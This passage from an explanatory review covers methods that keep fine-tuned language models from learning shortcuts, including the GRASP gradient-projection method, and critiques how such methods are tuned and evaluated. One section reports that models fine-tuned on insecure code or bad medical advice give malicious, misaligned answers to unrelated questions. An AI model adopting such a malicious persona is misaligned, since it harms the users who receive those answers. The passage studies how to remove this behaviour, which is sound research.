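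Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that current methods make predictions less biased but are a poor way to get unbiased representations. But a model may need to represent a cue to treat it correctly. To label "The lawyer visited the doctors" correctly, BERT has to stop using word overlap as evidence of entailment and rely more on word order. A clear internal signal that the sentences share all their words could help it do so. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that the cue's greater extractability isn't necessarily bad.

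The main model may instead learn to cancel the cue, as it did in Clark and colleagues' token experiment, where it gave the label indicated by the cue less probability than chance. This outcome is less favourable because the model still has to detect the cue, and depends on it as much as a model that follows it.

The probe results can't distinguish these cases, but counterfactual edits could. If overlap only affects how closely the model compares the sentences, removing it should barely change the model's answer. If the model lowers the entailment score to offset the overlap, removing the overlap should raise the probability of entailment.

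If someone later fine-tunes the corrected model on new data, the cue is easier for the next output layer to pick up, so a correction made for one dataset may not last.

### Restricting what fine-tuning can change

A different approach is to keep fine-tuning from moving the model far from its pretrained weights. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021), Utama and colleagues studied models that answer sentence-pair tasks by filling in a blank, as in pretraining. These models relied on word overlap much less before fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on a few examples. Utama and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights θ₀, which in its simplest form is

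loss + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

This reduced the reliance on overlap. The result suggests that fine-tuning can damage useful knowledge the model already has, at least when the task resembles pretraining. But the penalty applies to changes that help with the task as well as to those that add a shortcut. It would also preserve any reliance on cues learned in pretraining, such as the reliance on gender that Sakib and colleagues found in a model without fine-tuning.

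Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to block only the harmful part of the change. Their method, GRASP, works with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning large language models that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction matrix Δ*W* at many places in the network. It has three stages:

1. They fine-tune the model normally.
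2. In each correction matrix, they use singular value decomposition to find the strongest single direction of change, described by an output vector *u* and an input vector *v*.
3. They discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start. At every step, they remove the part of the gradient *G* that lies along the stored direction:

*G* ← *G* − ⟨*G*, *uv*ᵀ⟩*uv*ᵀ

The pretrained model keeps whatever it already had along that direction, but fine-tuning can't add to it. Shin and colleagues suppressed a shortcut in video models in a similar way, but they first linked the directions to answering without the video, which GRASP doesn't require.

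It relies on three assumptions instead. The shortcut must push the weights in the same direction on every example, the task must spread its changes over many directions, and the shortcut must produce a much larger push than the task does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the strongest direction matches the shortcut. With a large dataset, it is about

1 − 2*m*/(*a*√*r*)

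where *a* is the strength of the shortcut's push, *m* is the strength of the task's, and *r* is the number of directions the task uses. A perfect match is 1. If the shortcut is five times as strong and the task uses 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If both are equally strong and the task uses four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on text-generating models. Earlier researchers had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee's team treats this as a shortcut, in which the model learns the malicious persona behind the training examples along with the coding task.

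| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour | Standard fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32-billion-weight model | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5-billion-weight model | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Right-leaning financial posts, 1.5-billion-weight model | Right-leaning answers on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |

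On the coding task, 92.3% of completions contained a vulnerability with GRASP, compared with 93.9% after standard fine-tuning, so the model kept most of the intended skill. The rate of zero was measured on 800 answers, so the true rate could still be a few tenths of a percent. On the political topics, 33.6% of the answers leaned right before any fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the shift.

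Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where they expected the assumptions to hold, and they didn't test a BERT-type classifier. MNLI may be a poor fit because it contains several cues that push towards different labels, so we have no reason to expect one dominant shortcut direction. If pretraining has made the core feature easy to extract, the strongest direction of change could also be the one that links the core feature to the labels. GRASP would then stop the model from learning the task and leave the cues in place. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the directions before removing them, which brings back some of the human judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

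### Choosing settings and judging the cost

Every method here has settings that affect how strongly it corrects the model, such as γ in the focal loss or the extra weight on mistakes in *Just Train Twice*. Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor basis for choosing these settings, because relying on cues raises it. Clark and colleagues had no separate data in which the cues behaved differently, so they chose the strength of their penalty using the test set, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

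On a version of the question-answering dataset SQuAD with misleading sentences added to the passages, the method with the tuned penalty scored 51.8%, compared with 47.2% for plain product of experts and 42.5% for standard training. Part of the advantage may come from access to the test set.

Developers can also use knowledge of the test when they choose which cue to correct. For the same experiment, Clark and colleagues built a bias-only model that ignored pronouns and numbers, because they knew that the misleading sentences never share these with the question. With a more general bias-only model, the score was 48.3%. The five overlap features they used for HANS are similarly close to the rules that McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to test. An improvement on HANS shows that developers can correct a cue they know about, but not that the model has become more robust in general.

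A fairer test would use one challenge set to choose the settings and another, with different cues, to report results. Ravuru and Srivastava come closer to this by finding their cues in MNLI alone and testing on HANS, SNLI and ANLI.

Some loss of in-distribution accuracy is expected when a model stops using a shortcut. In one of Clark and colleagues' token experiments, the start token matched the correct label 80% of the time. Standard training scored 86.5% when the test set had the same pattern and 69.4% when the tokens were random. A model trained with random tokens had no cue to learn and scored 78.9%. A model that ignored the cue should therefore score more than seven points below standard training on the test set with the pattern. Product of experts scored 81.3% on that test set and 76.3% with random tokens, so it had removed most of the model's reliance on the cue, but not all.

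The same reasoning applies to the small losses on MNLI. In both studies, correcting BERT with product of experts lowered its accuracy by about one point. If most of that accuracy had come from overlap, and the correction had removed most of BERT's reliance on overlap, the loss should have been much larger. Either overlap contributes little to BERT's MNLI score, or BERT still uses it where it helps, or other cues have replaced it. The counterfactual edits suggest that some reliance on overlap remains, and a bias-only model for overlap does not correct for cues such as "not".
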